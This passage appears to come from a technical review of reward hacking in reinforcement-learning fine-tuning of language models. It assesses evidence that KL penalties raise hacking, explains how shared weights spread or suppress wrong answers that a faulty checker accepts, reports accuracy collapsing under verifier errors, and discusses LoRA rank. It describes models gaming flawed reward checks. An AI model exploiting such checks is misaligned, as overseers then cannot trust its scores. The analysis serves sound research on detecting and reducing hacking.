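In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that a tighter restriction can increase hacking. They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then continued training each policy against a group of learned reward models. Their measure of hacking damage, the accumulated excess of proxy reward over true reward, rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as β increased.

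This is weak evidence. The penalty in the later stage also grew with β, so the experiment changed two things at once. The measure divides each reward by its starting value, and in one run it swung to about −3 million, which suggests that a starting value was close to zero. The proposed explanation is that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, but the measured variety was almost the same at all three values of β. The proof sketch for this explanation implies the opposite, that variety increases with β.

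### Exploits that work on one prompt or on all of them

Simple shortcuts have another advantage that doesn't depend on limited capacity. They often work on many prompts, so training on each prompt reinforces the same change. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) models a LoRA update as a sum of gradients from individual examples, each with a shortcut part and a remainder. Suppose the shortcut part always points in the same direction and has size 1, while the remainder has size 3 but points in an unrelated direction each time. Over 1,000 examples, the shortcut parts add up to 1,000 and the remainders to about 95. An update limited to one direction would mostly contain the shortcut. Useful skills can add up in the same way, though, and the strongest direction of an ordinary reinforcement learning update accounts for most of the gains in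 reasoning.

The multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues isolates the effect of sharing weights across problems. Their checker accepted exactly one wrong answer for each of the 64 problems, and they varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

For a particular wrong answer h, the main effect of sharing is approximately

push on h ∝ sum over problems of K × policy(h) × (accepted − pass rate).

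"Accepted" is 1 if the checker accepts h on that problem and 0 otherwise. The pass rate is the probability that the checker accepts the policy's answer. K measures how strongly training on one problem carries over to another. It is the inner product of the gradients of log policy(h) on the two problems.

Suppose K and policy(h) are the same on all 64 problems and the pass rate is 0.5. If h passes on 16 problems, the bracketed terms sum to 16 × 0.5 − 48 × 0.5 = −16, so training suppresses h. If it passes on 48, the sum is +16 and h spreads. Once the pass rate reaches 0.9, the sum for an h that passes on 48 problems is 48 × 0.1 − 16 × 0.9 = −9.6, so an exploit can grow early in training and shrink later. This effect never pushes down an answer that passes on all 64 problems. Li and colleagues caution that other effects are about as large, so the formula suggests the direction of change but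 does not predict the final amount of hacking.

The wrong answer initially made up about 13 percent of accepted responses. With GRPO, that share fell by 10.3 percentage points when the answer was accepted on only one problem and rose by 66.3 points when it was accepted on all of them. The effect switched from suppression to amplification when the answer was accepted on roughly 27 percent of the problems.

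To confirm that sharing was responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the transformer, with the same starting weights and number of training steps. With separate copies, the number of problems that accepted an answer made almost no difference. Even when all of them accepted it, hacking fell by 9 points and accuracy reached 95.9 percent. This control used exact gradients with Adam instead of GRPO, but sharing had an effect in the same direction under both.

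The threshold also depends on the starting model. In another test, the model began with about the same probability of giving a particular wrong answer on every problem. Sharing then suppressed that answer even when the checker accepted it on half of the problems, because the other half lowered its probability just as often. Amplification is more likely when a model makes a mistake mainly on the problems where the checker accepts it.

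A KL penalty can stop training from reducing hacking in this setting. For a wrong answer that only one problem accepted, ordinary training reduced hacking by 10.4 points and reached 97.8 percent accuracy. Raising β to 0.3 removed the whole reduction and lowered accuracy to 82.1 percent. The penalty pulled the policy back towards the optimum of the penalised objective, which keeps the reference policy's mix of correct and incorrect accepted answers. Preserving that mix helps only if training would otherwise make it worse.

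Training with a faulty checker sometimes makes a model's answers much less accurate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a GRPO experiment in which the checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. If the proportion of correct answers among those accepted had stayed the same, about 44 percent would have been correct. Both changes occurred in all five seeds, after only 320 sampled responses per run.

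The multiplication experiment used a tiny model with two-digit answers, and the researchers planted the wrong answers in its early training. It convincingly identifies a mechanism, but it is unknown how strongly that mechanism acts in large language models.

### Whether lower rank means more sharing

If each prompt had its own copy of the model, each copy could change independently, whereas a low-rank update changes the model for all prompts along the same few directions. Lowering the rank might therefore increase sharing between prompts and amplify exploits that work on all of them. This is untested, and a simple calculation shows why it could be wrong.

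Early in training, only LoRA's matrix B changes much, while A stays close to its random starting values. In a single layer, the effect of one prompt's update on another prompt then depends on how similar their inputs are after A reduces them to r numbers, where r is the rank. Two unrelated inputs of 2,048 numbers are nearly perpendicular, but a random reduction makes them less so. Their cosine is typically about ±0.13 at rank 64 and ±0.35 at rank 8, and it is always 1 or −1 at rank 1.

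Lower rank therefore makes unrelated prompts interfere with each other more at the start of training. But the interference is as likely to be negative as positive, so rewarding an exploit on one prompt may make it less likely on another. An exploit spreads when updates from different prompts push its probability in the same direction, and a random A doesn't make that happen more often. Later in training, A changes too and may come to pick out patterns that many prompts share. That could favour general skills just as much as exploits that work everywhere.

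Existing comparisons of ranks suggest only a small effect. In the Stanford project by Gernitis, the exploit was to write more reasoning steps, which worked on every problem. If low rank strongly amplified such exploits, the rank-1 policies should have collapsed well before the fully fine-tuned ones, but they did not.

Low rank may be more useful against errors specific to single prompts, such as a bug in one problem's tests. This would fit Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker directions of an update mainly help a policy fit its training set.

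For exploits that work on every problem, correcting the checker looks like a better use of effort than adjusting the rank. Li and colleagues compared two corrections that removed the same number of errors. Removing the one wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem led to 98.7 percent accuracy after training, while removing the scattered wrong answers led to 90.9 percent. At a learning rate three times higher, the gap grew to 38 points.
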